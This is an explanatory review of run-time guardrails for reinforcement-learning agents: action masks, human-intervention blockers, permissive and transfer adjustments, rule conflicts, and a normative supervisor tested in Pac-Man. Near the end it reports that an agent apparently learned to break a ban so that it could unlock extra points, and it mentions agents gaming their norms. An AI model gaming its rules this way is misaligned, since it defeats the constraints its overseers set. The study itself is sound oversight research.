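Prohibiting an action at run time doesn't require retraining the agent. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that a shield intervenes before an unsafe action occurs and works regardless of how the controller learned. The shield can either correct the command or hand over to a backup controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such corrections as a normal part of a control system and says that real systems rarely execute a network's output directly.

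### Masks and penalties in training

Most experiments on masks concern training, where designers use them to remove actions that the rules of a game make impossible. The main alternative is to subtract reward whenever the agent tries such an action. *VAM* (2026), which uses masks to train a model on chess, explains that a finite penalty discourages an action, while an infinite one amounts to a mask.

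Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in a small strategy game where agents harvested resources. Masked agents averaged a score of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties, the best setting also averaged 40 on the smallest map, but no setting averaged more than 1 on the larger maps. On the largest map, an agent choosing a unit at random had about a 0.3 percent chance of picking one it could command, so it seldom earned a reward. Each result averages only four training runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

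*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why training without masks goes badly. If an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase, "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses the same weights for every state, so the probability at the staircase also falls, before the agent has ever reached it. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, an upper bound on that probability shrinks exponentially as these updates accumulate. A mask prevents this because a removed action receives no updates.

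When Huang and Ontañón removed the action mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. The policy had never learned to avoid the actions that the mask had always blocked. An observer can therefore delete a prohibition they added at run time without harming the robot's skills, but should keep any mask that the policy trained with.

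If the correct mask isn't available at run time, a learned one may work nearly as well. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions were valid, and their agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with correct ones. The largest risk with a learned mask is a mistake about a rarely valid action, such as descending the stairs, because the whole task may depend on that action.

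Working out the mask can itself take a lot of computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where checking whether one change is allowed may take extensive simulation. They call penalties "fundamentally flawed" for learning validity, because penalties mix a definite yes-or-no answer with noisy rewards. Their agent tries actions and records which are proven valid, proven invalid or still uncertain. If a fixed number of features determines validity through a linear formula, and every attempt reveals the formula's exact value, the agent need not make more mistakes than there are features. Those mistakes are acceptable in a simulator, but not where an invalid action could cause physical harm.

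### Learning what to block from a person

Saunders and colleagues tested whether software could learn prohibitions by watching a person make them. In their method, Human Intervention RL, a person watches an agent learn and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier, which they call the Blocker, then learns to imitate those decisions and takes over. The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game:

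| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

A person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

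The researchers set the Blocker to block too much rather than too little, and in Pong this worked even with agents the Blocker had not trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing them. This is good evidence that a prohibition can hold whatever the base policy prefers, at least when the forbidden outcome is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of a screen.

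Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied. An early Blocker failed when the agent, which was still learning, reached situations unlike the Blocker's training examples. Correcting mislabelled examples and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. If deaths were independent, that rate would mean about a 63 percent chance of at least one death in 10,000 frames.

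Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the agent avoided the bottom of the screen, it stopped seeing examples of why it should. After its weights were fixed, a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about 0.003 times per game when it sampled its actions and never when it always took the top one.

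The agent could avoid every catastrophe in these experiments by changing its action at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looks wrong. Prohibiting the final action would be too late, so the observer would need to identify and forbid the earlier mistake.

The amount of human work is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time to judge one frame, the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. The job takes longer when the agent attempts catastrophes less often, because the person has to wait for examples. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, the estimate rises to about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms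 to explore, they estimate at least a year.

A shorter version of the study, also called *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), estimates that supervising all 5 million Space Invaders frames would take 125 hours. A person spent 4 hours labelling 40,000 frames, and at that rate 5 million would take 500 hours, so the 125-hour estimate may assume that one label covers several frames.

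*UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the supervisor's job. A second learned agent decides when to intervene, which action to substitute and when to hand control back to a robot's policy, while a person stays ready to take over if the agent fails.

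## Permitting an action and transferring preference to another

When an observer prohibits an action, the base policy picks the replacement. If the observer knows what the robot should do, they can use a permissive or a transfer adjustment instead.

### Making an action more likely

A permissive adjustment multiplies an action's probability by a factor *k* greater than 1 and then renormalises:

p′(a) = k × p(a) / total, for the favoured action

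p′(b) = p(b) / total, for every other action

Suppose the person at breakfast wants more guidance, so the observer triples the preference for telling them what to do.

| Action | Before | After tripling | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.385 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.231 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.346 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.038 |

If the condition holds only to degree *d*, the software can multiply the preference by 1 + (k − 1)d instead of *k*, so a half-true condition would double it here.

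If an agent produces logits, the same result can be reached by adding a number to one of them. Adding *b* to a logit multiplies its exponential by *e* to the power *b*, so the two methods match when *b* is the natural logarithm of *k*. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives this equivalence for image classifiers that lean towards certain classes. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and adding it to the logit for telling raises that logit from 1.10 to 2.20. The exponentials become 10, 6, 9 and 1, which add up to 26, so the probability of telling is 9/26, or 0.346. The ratio of milk to cereal stays at 10:6, while the ratio of telling to milk rises from 3:10 to 9:10.

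Adding ln *k* to an option's logit also multiplies its odds by exactly *k*. *RATIO* (2026), which corrects the scores of compressed language models, shows that the logarithm of an option's odds equals its logit minus ln S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of the other options' logits. The addition leaves S unchanged, so the log odds rise by ln *k*. Here the odds of telling rise from 3:17 to 9:17, although its probability rises only 2.3 times.

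A robot that samples its actions now gives guidance more than twice as often, but one that always takes the top action still fetches the milk, since 0.385 is the largest probability. To make the second robot give guidance, the factor would have to exceed 0.50/0.15, or about 3.33. Q-values can be negative, so with them the observer should add a bonus larger than the gap between the action's value and the top action's value, instead of multiplying.

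The same factor also has different effects in different states. A factor of three raises an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.029, but from 0.90 to only 0.964. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) measures such changes in a language model by comparing the model with and without a fixed set of logit additions at each position in a text, and recording how far the log-probability of the chosen token (a word or part of one) moved. An observer could likewise log the probabilities before and after each adjustment, because they can't tell from the factor alone how much the robot's behaviour will change.

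### When the probability is zero

Multiplying an action's probability has no effect if that probability is zero. Adding 1.10 to its logit doesn't help either, because minus infinity plus 1.10 is still minus infinity. An exact zero usually comes from a mask, though rounding can produce one when a logit is far below the highest. Multiplication also does little for tiny probabilities, since tripling one in a million gives only three in a million.

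A minimum probability *m* ensures that an action has at least that probability, whatever its old probability *p*. If *p* is below *m*, the software raises it to *m* and multiplies the probabilities of all the other actions by (1 − m)/(1 − p). For example, suppose waiting has a probability of zero, and milk, cereal and telling have 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. A minimum of 0.20 for waiting reduces the others to 0.424, 0.256 and 0.12.

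*Guided-RLVR* (2026) calculates a similar adjustment on logits to guide exploration while language models train. The user chooses a target probability *t* for one token, and the software works out what to add to that token's logit *z*. The exact amount is:

addition = ln(t / (1 − t)) + ln S − z

Raising the probability of telling from 0.15 to 0.50 in the breakfast example requires an addition of ln 1 + ln 17 − ln 3, or about 1.73. The other three probabilities fall to 0.29 for milk, 0.18 for cereal and 0.03 for waiting. If the token's probability is already above the target, the formula gives a negative number, which *Guided-RLVR* replaces with zero so that the adjustment never lowers a preference. No finite addition can give a masked action a nonzero probability, so the software has to remove the mask first or set the new probability directly.

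A minimum probability needs a narrower condition than a multiplying factor does, because it raises an action's probability most where the base policy makes the action least likely. Suppose the policy gives "light the burner" a probability of 0.0001 when a dishcloth is lying on the stove. Tripling that probability makes almost no difference, but with a minimum of 0.20, a robot that samples its actions from the policy would light the burner one time in five.

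### Encouraging, allowing and commanding

In everyday speech, permitting something usually means lifting a ban. Suppose the observer stopped the robot from talking while a baby was asleep, and when the baby wakes, someone says "you can talk again". The observer should delete the prohibition, which returns telling to 0.15. A permissive adjustment would be wrong here. Tripling the value for telling has no effect while the ban holds it at zero, and if the observer also removes the ban, the robot becomes more talkative than it was before the baby fell asleep.

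The literature uses "permissive" both for raising an action's probability and for allowing the action. Brawer and colleagues' permissive overlays do the first. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* applies the same three kinds of overlay to language models, and its permissive overlays encourage desirable actions by expanding the set of actions the system may take. Its formula multiplies each action's probability by one if the action is admissible and by zero otherwise. This can readmit an action, but it can't make the action more likely relative to other admissible actions than it was under the base policy.

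That system encourages the model through feedback and repeated attempts. One example requires a reply to score at least 0.50 for empathy when the user is frustrated. If a reply scores 0.21, the system rejects it and has the model try again. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system accepts a reply scoring 0.47 but may prompt the model to acknowledge the user's feelings a little more next time. This works because a language model can read the feedback and write something new. A robot with four fixed actions can't respond this way, so the observer has to change the robot's preference values.

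A command goes further and makes the robot take the action. The command "Tell me what to do now" sets the probability of telling to one and masks every other action. A large enough factor has nearly the same effect. For example, a factor of 561 raises the probability of telling from 0.15 to 0.99. But an observer who wants a command should issue one explicitly, because a very large factor left on the list would make the robot talk at almost every decision. A command should normally expire once the robot has carried it out.

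### Moving preference to a named action

A transfer takes a fraction *f* of the source action's probability and adds it to the target:

p′(source) = (1 − f) × p(source)

p′(target) = p(target) + f × p(source)

All other probabilities stay the same and the total is still one, so the software doesn't need to renormalise. If the condition is only partly true, the software can multiply *f* by *d*, the degree to which the condition is true.

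Suppose the person wants to get the milk themselves but would like to be told where it is. Moving 80 percent of the preference for fetching milk to telling takes 0.40 from one and gives it to the other:

| Action | Before | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Telling is now the most likely action, and a robot that takes the top action will choose it whenever the fraction is above 35 percent. If fetching milk were instead prohibited at 80 percent, the robot would most likely pour cereal. The base policy's ranking doesn't show which action the person would accept instead, so a person who wants a particular substitute has to name it.

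Up-weighting could also bring telling to 0.55, with a factor of about 6.9, but it would take probability from every other action. Cereal would fall from 0.30 to 0.16 even though nobody objected to it. In a state where the base policy gives fetching milk only 0.02, the transfer moves 0.016, so the robot hardly talks more than usual. Up-weighting by 6.9 would instead make the robot talkative wherever the adjustment's condition holds, whether or not anyone needs milk.

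A transfer can also raise an action's preference from zero, since 0 + 0.40 is 0.40. This is useful when the base policy never learned to favour a good alternative, but hazardous when the preference is zero because the robot can't perform the action.

For an agent with logits, the software can convert them to probabilities, make the transfer and take logarithms again. In the example, this lowers the milk logit by 1.61 and raises the telling logit by 1.30. The increase depends on the probabilities of both actions, so applying the same two changes in the next state would not produce an 80 percent transfer.

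### Checking that the target is a real substitute

Brawer and colleagues describe a transfer as useful when an equivalent alternative is available. In their example, the alternative to doing a step is explaining it. Whether the two are equivalent depends on their effects, what they require and how long they take.

Fetching the milk puts it on the counter, but telling the person where it is does so only if the person hears, understands and decides to go. If the milk doesn't arrive, the base policy may still start a recipe that needs it. The observer can test for this by running both actions from the same starting state and comparing the resulting states, including cases where the person is slow or ignores the advice.

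The two actions also have different preconditions. Fetching the milk requires a free gripper and a clear path to the fridge, while telling someone to fetch it requires a working loudspeaker and a person within earshot who can reach the milk. The transfer's condition should therefore include the target action's preconditions, such as "someone is in the kitchen with a free hand". Otherwise, the robot may give the instruction when nobody is there to follow it.

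A robot can say "the milk is on the top shelf" in a few seconds, but the person might need a minute to get it. In the meantime, the state still includes milk in the fridge, so the base policy still favours fetching it and the transfer still applies. A robot that takes the top action will repeat the sentence at every decision until the person gets the milk. To prevent this, the state needs to record that the robot has given the instruction, and the rule needs to let the robot wait a reasonable time afterwards.

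Delay can also make a substitute unsafe. Telling someone that a pan is burning may get the burner turned off, but it stays on while they put down what they are holding. Transferring preference from "turn the burner off" to "tell the person" would therefore be a bad rule even if people nearly always acted on the warning.

An observer may want the robot to explain every step, which requires transferring preference from physical actions to explanations. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* describes its transfers as shifts from one class of actions to another. A cooking robot's software should match each physical action with its own explanation, so that preference for fetching milk goes to explaining where the milk is. If it pooled the preference and spread it over all the explanations, the robot might explain how to pour cereal when the next step was to get the milk.

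### Targets the robot can't use

If the loudspeaker breaks, moving 0.40 of preference to telling would make the robot try to speak on more than half its decisions without producing any sound. The software should check that the target action is available before moving any preference, and then it has to decide what happens to the source action.

Removing telling without reducing the source action, fetching milk, gives fetching milk a probability of 0.59 after renormalising, so the robot will probably do what the person asked it not to do. Cutting the source by 80 percent anyway gives milk 0.22 and cereal 0.67. The better choice depends on the reason for the request. Someone who was enjoying the exercise of getting things themselves might be happy to have the milk brought when the robot can't talk, but someone who said "don't go near the fridge, just tell me" would want the cut to remain.

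An observer can also list further targets in order, such as showing the instruction on a screen and then waiting. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails* suggests a library of fallback actions, each with conditions for when it suits the current state. A ban on the target creates a similar problem and also raises the question of which rule should take priority.

### Chains of transfers

Two transfers can form a chain when the target of one is the source of the other. Suppose one rule moves 80 percent of the preference for fetching milk to telling. The person then takes a phone call, and a second rule moves 80 percent of the preference for telling to waiting. The result depends on which rule the software applies first:

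| Action | Base policy | Milk rule, then phone rule | Phone rule, then milk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

If the milk rule is applied first, it moves preference to telling, and the phone rule then moves that preference to waiting. If the phone rule is applied first, it moves only the original 0.15, and the milk rule then makes telling the most likely action while the person is on the phone. Calculating both transfers from the base policy's original numbers and applying them together gives the same result as the last column, so that doesn't solve the problem either.

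The milk rule should come first here, because the phone rule is about whether the robot should talk at all. If the second rule only corrected a general tendency to talk too much, the last column might be closer to what the observer wanted. When someone adds a rule, the software can at least detect a chain and show both results.

It should also detect loops. If one rule moves all the preference from milk to telling and another moves it all back, the target of the last rule ends up with the whole 0.65. Neither result reflects a deliberate choice, and a person who added the rules weeks apart may not realise they interact.

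### Transfers between Q-values

Q-values, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose fetching milk has a Q-value of 8, pouring cereal 7, telling 5 and waiting 2. Moving 80 percent of milk's value to telling leaves milk at 1.6 and raises telling to 11.4. This gives the order the observer wanted, but 11.4 is higher than the reward the agent predicted for any action. When the value being moved is negative, preference moves the wrong way. If milk were at −2, moving 80 percent of it would raise milk to −0.4 and lower telling by 1.6.

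For an agent that takes the top action, the simplest remedy is to swap the two values when the source ranks higher and otherwise leave them unchanged. Telling then gets 8 and milk gets 5. The robot talks in situations where it would have fetched milk, and it still pours cereal wherever cereal ranked above both. A swap cannot transfer only part of the preference, such as 80 percent.

To transfer a fraction of one action's preference to another, the software can convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and move that fraction of the first action's probability. An engineer first has to choose a temperature, which divides every Q-value before the conversion. At a temperature of 1, milk starts with a probability of 0.70, and telling ends at 0.60 after an 80 percent transfer. At a temperature of 5, milk starts at 0.37 and telling ends at 0.51 after the same transfer. The engineer's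 choice of temperature therefore affects how often the robot talks as much as the observer's choice of percentage does.

### Substituting a familiar situation

Sometimes the person can't name a substitute because they don't know what the robot will do. *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who has often watched a robot arm carry cups and now wants to water flowers with it. The person plans to turn the robot's wrist and pour while the arm moves along the flower bed. Training penalised the policy for spilling, and the person has never seen what the robot does during a spill.

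Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA) changes the state that the policy receives and leaves the action preferences unchanged. The software stores states from runs like those the user has watched. When a detector finds that the current state is unlike them, the software gives the policy the closest stored state instead, and the policy acts as though the cup were still upright. The user keeps control of the wrist throughout.

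The method assumes that people expect a robot in an unfamiliar state to do what it does in the most similar familiar state. Formally, a familiar state is a good substitute if the action the robot takes there would bring it closer to where the person predicted it would be. The software can't observe that prediction directly, so it uses the distance between states instead.

Sheidlower and colleagues had first tried this in a simulation where an artificial user steered an agent sideways and the policy controlled its vertical movement. The user needed to visit points outside the area where the policy had trained. One unmodified agent reached both points only half the time. Another had learned to return quickly to its usual area, which worked against the user. With IODA, the user reached all the points and then the main goal.

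In the later study, 18 people used a real robot arm that carried a cup of beads past five containers. Each person watched the robot carry the cup normally and then tried three versions in varying order, with up to a minute for each. They had to fill the containers as evenly as possible while using as many beads as they could. The score for each attempt was the total amount by which the containers fell short of 68 grams each.

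| Version | What the arm did during pouring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered policy | Often moved away from the flower bed | Largest error and worst match with expectations |
| STOP | Halted until the spilling ended | Smaller error, but slower |
| IODA | Roughly followed its usual path | Smallest error and best match with expectations |

The advantage was very large over the unaltered policy but modest over STOP. The Bayes factor for pouring error against STOP was 2.97, meaning that the results were about three times as probable if the versions differed as if they did not. A study with repeated attempts might find a smaller gap, because people adapted to the other versions. Many learned to use STOP by trial and error, and five of the 18 managed to pour with the unaltered policy by waiting until the cup neared the end of the bed.

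Sheidlower and colleagues also found that people poured better when the robot matched their expectations more closely. That correlation is weak evidence that predictability improved their pouring. People rated the robot after pouring, so a good result may have raised their ratings. Also, an arm that drifts away from the flowers would spoil the task even for someone who expected the drift.

IODA and a transfer adjustment can both replace one behaviour with another, but a transfer's target can be read in a rule. IODA's replacement depends on which recorded state the software calculates to be closest, and the policy then acts on partly false information. If that recorded state has no hand beside the cup, a policy that would have avoided the hand may steer the robot into it. A safer design would substitute only the wrist angle and keep the real readings for people and obstacles. It should also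 be easy to turn off, because stopping during a spill is correct when the cup holds hot coffee but a mistake when someone is watering flowers.

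## Applying several rules at once and settling conflicts

The result of combining the milk rule and the phone rule depended on which one the software applied first. Many other pairs of rules give the same result in either order, so the observer only has to think about order in some cases.

### Which rules can go in any order

Prohibitions and permissive factors both multiply an action's probability, so they can be applied in any order. Renormalising between steps doesn't change the result, because it divides every probability by the same total. Suppose one rule cuts the probability of fetching milk by 80 percent and another triples the probability of telling the person what to do. In either order, the values before the final renormalisation are in the ratio 0.10 for milk, 0.30 for cereal, 0.45 for telling and 0.05 for waiting, and telling ends at 0.50. A ban multiplies by zero, so it can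 also go anywhere in a list of such rules.

Minimum probabilities are different because they set a value instead of multiplying one. If the software bans telling and then applies a minimum of 0.20, the robot talks one time in five, but if it applies the minimum first, the robot never talks. Order can also matter when a rule's condition refers to the preferences, as in "if fetching milk is the top action", because an earlier rule may have changed which action is on top. The software can prevent this by testing every condition against the base policy's original numbers.

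Transfers add as well as multiply. Suppose a transfer moves a fraction *f* of milk's probability to telling, and another rule multiplies milk by *m* and telling by *t*. Before renormalising, telling ends with one of these values:

Transfer first: t × (p(tell) + f × p(milk))

Transfer second: t × p(tell) + f × m × p(milk)

The first value minus the second is f × p(milk) × (t − m), and every other action gets the same value in both orders. The order therefore makes no difference when the other rule treats milk and telling alike. For example, a ban on pouring cereal can come before or after the transfer. The order makes a large difference when the other rule bans the transfer's target.

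Suppose someone wants the robot to tell them where the milk is instead of fetching it, so the observer transfers all the preference for fetching milk to telling. But someone else has banned talking because a baby is asleep.

| Action | Base policy | Transfer, then ban | Ban, then transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0.353 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0 | 0.588 |
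| Wait | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.059 |

If the transfer comes first, telling rises to 0.65 and the ban then reduces it to zero. Cereal and waiting share the remaining probability, so cereal gets 0.30/0.35. If the ban comes first, renormalising raises milk to 0.50/0.85, or 0.588, and the transfer then moves all of it to telling. Telling is now the most likely action despite the ban, and the robot does it almost four times as often as it would with no rules.

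### Why hard bans go last

The software should apply transfers, factors and minimum probabilities, then hard bans, and then renormalise, so that no other adjustment can bring back a banned action.

Even when this works, it loses part of what the person asked for. In the example, the person wanted 0.50 of preference to go to telling, but the ban deleted it. The robot pours cereal because the base policy happened to rank cereal above waiting. The software can at least detect that a transfer's target is banned and report it, or try the next target if the observer has listed several.

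Applying bans last also means that no permission, however strong, can override one. If the robot should wake the baby when a pan catches fire, the observer has to write that exception into the ban's condition. A transfer can also remove the last permitted action. If the household also bans pouring cereal and waiting, the three bans alone still let the robot fetch milk, but adding the transfer leaves it no permitted action.

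Soft prohibitions have no obvious place in the order. If the observer cuts talking by 80 percent instead of banning it, telling ends at 0.27 when the transfer comes first and at 0.60 when the cut comes first. Someone who dislikes noise would want the cut to cover all talking, including talk that replaces another action, so the cut should come after the transfer.

### How rules come into conflict

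Some rules contradict each other directly, such as "always tell me the next step" and "never tell me the next step". Other contradictions are harder to see because the rules name different actions. A robot that does one thing at a time can't obey both "pour the cereal at eight" and "turn off the burner at eight". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds constraints under which an obligation to take one action forbids all the others, so software can find the contradiction by ordinary logic.

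Rules that are sensible on their own can overlap by accident. *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context* (2013) gives an example from computer security, where one policy lets a user read a group of files and another forbids that user from reading one of them. In a kitchen, the rules "don't talk while the baby is asleep" and "warn anyone who comes near a lit burner" could go months without conflicting, until someone approaches a lit burner while the baby is asleep.

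*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) separates conflicts in what the rules mean from conflicts that the situation creates. Designers can check each new rule for contradictions in meaning. Situational conflicts arise between coherent rules when there isn't enough time or space to satisfy both, when satisfying one makes the other impossible, or when the agent doesn't know enough about the world. Nobody can list all of these in advance, so the agent still needs a way to settle conflicts at run time.

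People can also disagree. A parent may want silence during a nap, while a grandparent with poor eyesight wants the robot to describe everything it does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Jiminy, a system that considers the preferences and arguments of several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, before deciding what an agent may do. In Alcaraz's version, a logical reasoner decides whether each norm applies in the current context, including exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions, and a reinforcement-learning agent trains under its supervision. Because Alcaraz considers it hard to supply all these reasons by hand, the thesis adds an algorithm for extracting them.

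Finally, rules can leave an agent with only actions that accomplish nothing. For example, a robot that is supposed to make breakfast but is only permitted to wait can follow every rule, but it can't make breakfast.

### Deciding which rule wins

With a fixed priority, the higher-ranked rule always wins. The ranking may apply to individual rules, to the people who made them or to types of rule. Access-control systems, which decide who may use which files, often rank by effect, so that "deny" always beats "permit" or the reverse. Applying hard bans last is also a ranking by effect. A fixed priority is predictable and easy to explain, but someone has to choose the ranking before a conflict occurs.

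Ranking doesn't help when several instances of the same rule compete. Jones and colleagues simulated an uncrewed ship with a standing order to protect merchant vessels from pirates. Pirates attacked four vessels at once, and the ship could reach only one in time. The four duties ranked equally, so the ship needed further information to choose. Across 1,000 simulated cases, it prevented more ransom on average when it weighed each vessel's ransom value against the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest attack or the most valuable vessel.

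Another method gives priority to the more specific rule. "Warn people about fire while the baby is asleep" is an exception to "don't talk while the baby is asleep", because it applies in only some of the situations the second rule covers. This matches how people usually state exceptions. The method can't resolve a conflict when each rule also applies in situations the other doesn't, as with one rule for when the baby is asleep and another for when a person is near the stove.

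Letting the newer rule win works when one person changes their mind. If someone says "stop fetching the milk" and a minute later says "bring the milk after all", the second instruction should replace the first. When the rules come from different people, however, it gives control to whoever spoke last, so a child asking for pancakes could cancel a parent's rule about the stove. It makes sense to let the newer rule win only between rules of equal rank, and to let people withdraw only the safety rules they have authority over.

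A weighted compromise gives each rule some influence. Suppose one person triples the preference for telling and another cuts it by 80 percent. The combined factor is 0.6, so the preference for telling falls from 0.15 to about 0.10. A robot that samples its actions will talk a little less, which may satisfy neither person, while one that always takes the top action will fetch milk, as it would without either rule.

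Compromise can also sacrifice something people consider non-negotiable. In another of Jones and colleagues' simulations, a sailor has fallen overboard, and the ship must search while keeping enough fuel to reach port. A policy that weighed rescue against a safe return did reasonably well on average, but the ship sometimes turned back after spotting the sailor. A policy that never abandoned a sailor once spotted did almost as well on both measures. Few people would accept the first policy, although the researchers didn't ask people what they would have chosen.

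Some access-control systems reach a decision only if every applicable rule agrees. A kitchen robot could also work this way, asking the people in the room when its rules disagree. Asking takes time and attention, and the robot needs something safe to do while it waits. If it saves the answer as a priority of one rule over the other, it won't have to ask again at the next nap.

### A supervisor that reasons about rules

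Logic can settle many conflicts automatically once someone has written down which rules take precedence. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a program that does this for a trained agent while it runs, described in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A longer study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), tested it with more complicated rules.

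The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three types of rule:

- **Strict rules** hold without exception.
- **Defeasible rules** hold unless a stronger rule or an exception prevents it.
- **Defeaters** only stop another rule from reaching its conclusion, so they can express permissions.

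A separate list, the superiority relation, states which rule beats which. The conflict over the sleeping baby might look like this:

```
r1: baby_asleep  =>  forbidden to talk
r2: pan_burning  =>  obliged to talk
r2 > r1
```

To prove that the robot must talk, the software needs a rule for talking whose condition holds. Every rule against talking must also either have a false condition or be overridden by a stronger rule that applies. When the baby is asleep and the pan is burning, r2 overrides r1, so the robot must talk. Without the last line, the software could prove neither that the robot must talk nor that it must not. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor then treats the unresolved contradiction as a state with no compliant action.

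At each decision, the system works through five steps:

1. The agent's software sends the supervisor the current state and the possible actions.
2. A translator turns the state into logical facts and adds the rules that define terms in that state.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If one action is obligatory, it removes all the others.
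5. The policy takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

If no action complies, the supervisor looks for a "lesser evil". For each possible action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and runs the theorem prover again. The action's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. The supervisor forwards the action with the highest score, and the policy breaks any tie. The score doesn't reflect how serious a violation is, so waking a baby could count as much as letting a pan burn. Splitting one rule into two also increases its influence, which the person writing the rules may not intend.

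### What happened in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade the player from eating the ghosts.

Pac-Man can only move in four directions or stop, so to apply the rule "don't eat ghosts", the researchers had to define when a move counts as eating. Moving north, for example, counts if a scared ghost could enter the same cell on its next move. This definition is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may go elsewhere.

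They trained a policy for 250 games, in which it learned to hunt scared ghosts, and then ran 1,000 games with each set of rules:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| No eating the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| No eating ghosts or entering a power pellet's cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
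| No eating ghosts or entering the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The ban on eating ghosts cut the number eaten from 1.74 per game to about 0.04 and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The average score fell mainly because Pac-Man missed the points for eating ghosts. In the supervisor's logs, all but one of the remaining violations happened when scared ghosts blocked both ways out of a passage, and the other happened in a dead end. The researchers proved that these are the only two situations in which the rule leaves no compliant move. These results are strong evidence that the supervisor works when it knows every position exactly and has only five actions to check.

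The fourth set of rules was meant to prevent all violations by keeping the ghosts from becoming scared. Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but under these rules it lost 86 percent of its games. The extra bans created more places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also did not account for the bans. When its top-ranked move led through a forbidden cell, the supervisor removed that move, and the next-ranked move was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until something else changed or a ghost caught it.

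Checking for an empty list of actions would not have detected this fault, because stopping was always permitted. Detecting it requires monitoring whether the agent is still making progress. In the fifth set, the forbidden regions contained food that Pac-Man needed to win, so no policy could win without breaking the rules.

The researchers also used the logs to repair rules. In an early trial of 100 games with a less trained agent, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost despite the ban. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the ghost turned blue only after Pac-Man had committed to the move. The researchers added a rule against approaching a power pellet when a ghost was near, and the next 100 games had no violations. In the later trials of 1,000 games, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra rule.

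A permission that takes effect only after a violation gives a learning agent a reason to commit one. In one version, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once it had broken the ban. Over 1,000 games, it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra points taught the agent to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. However, the plain ban led to about 43 violations, so the increase could be chance. Alcaraz studies a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms.

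A contrary-to-duty obligation is a better way to plan for violations. It states what the agent must do if it breaks another rule, as in "if you have to talk while the baby is asleep, whisper". Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man ate a ghost, it had to do so while standing still. When every move could lead to eating a ghost, the supervisor then recommended only stopping.

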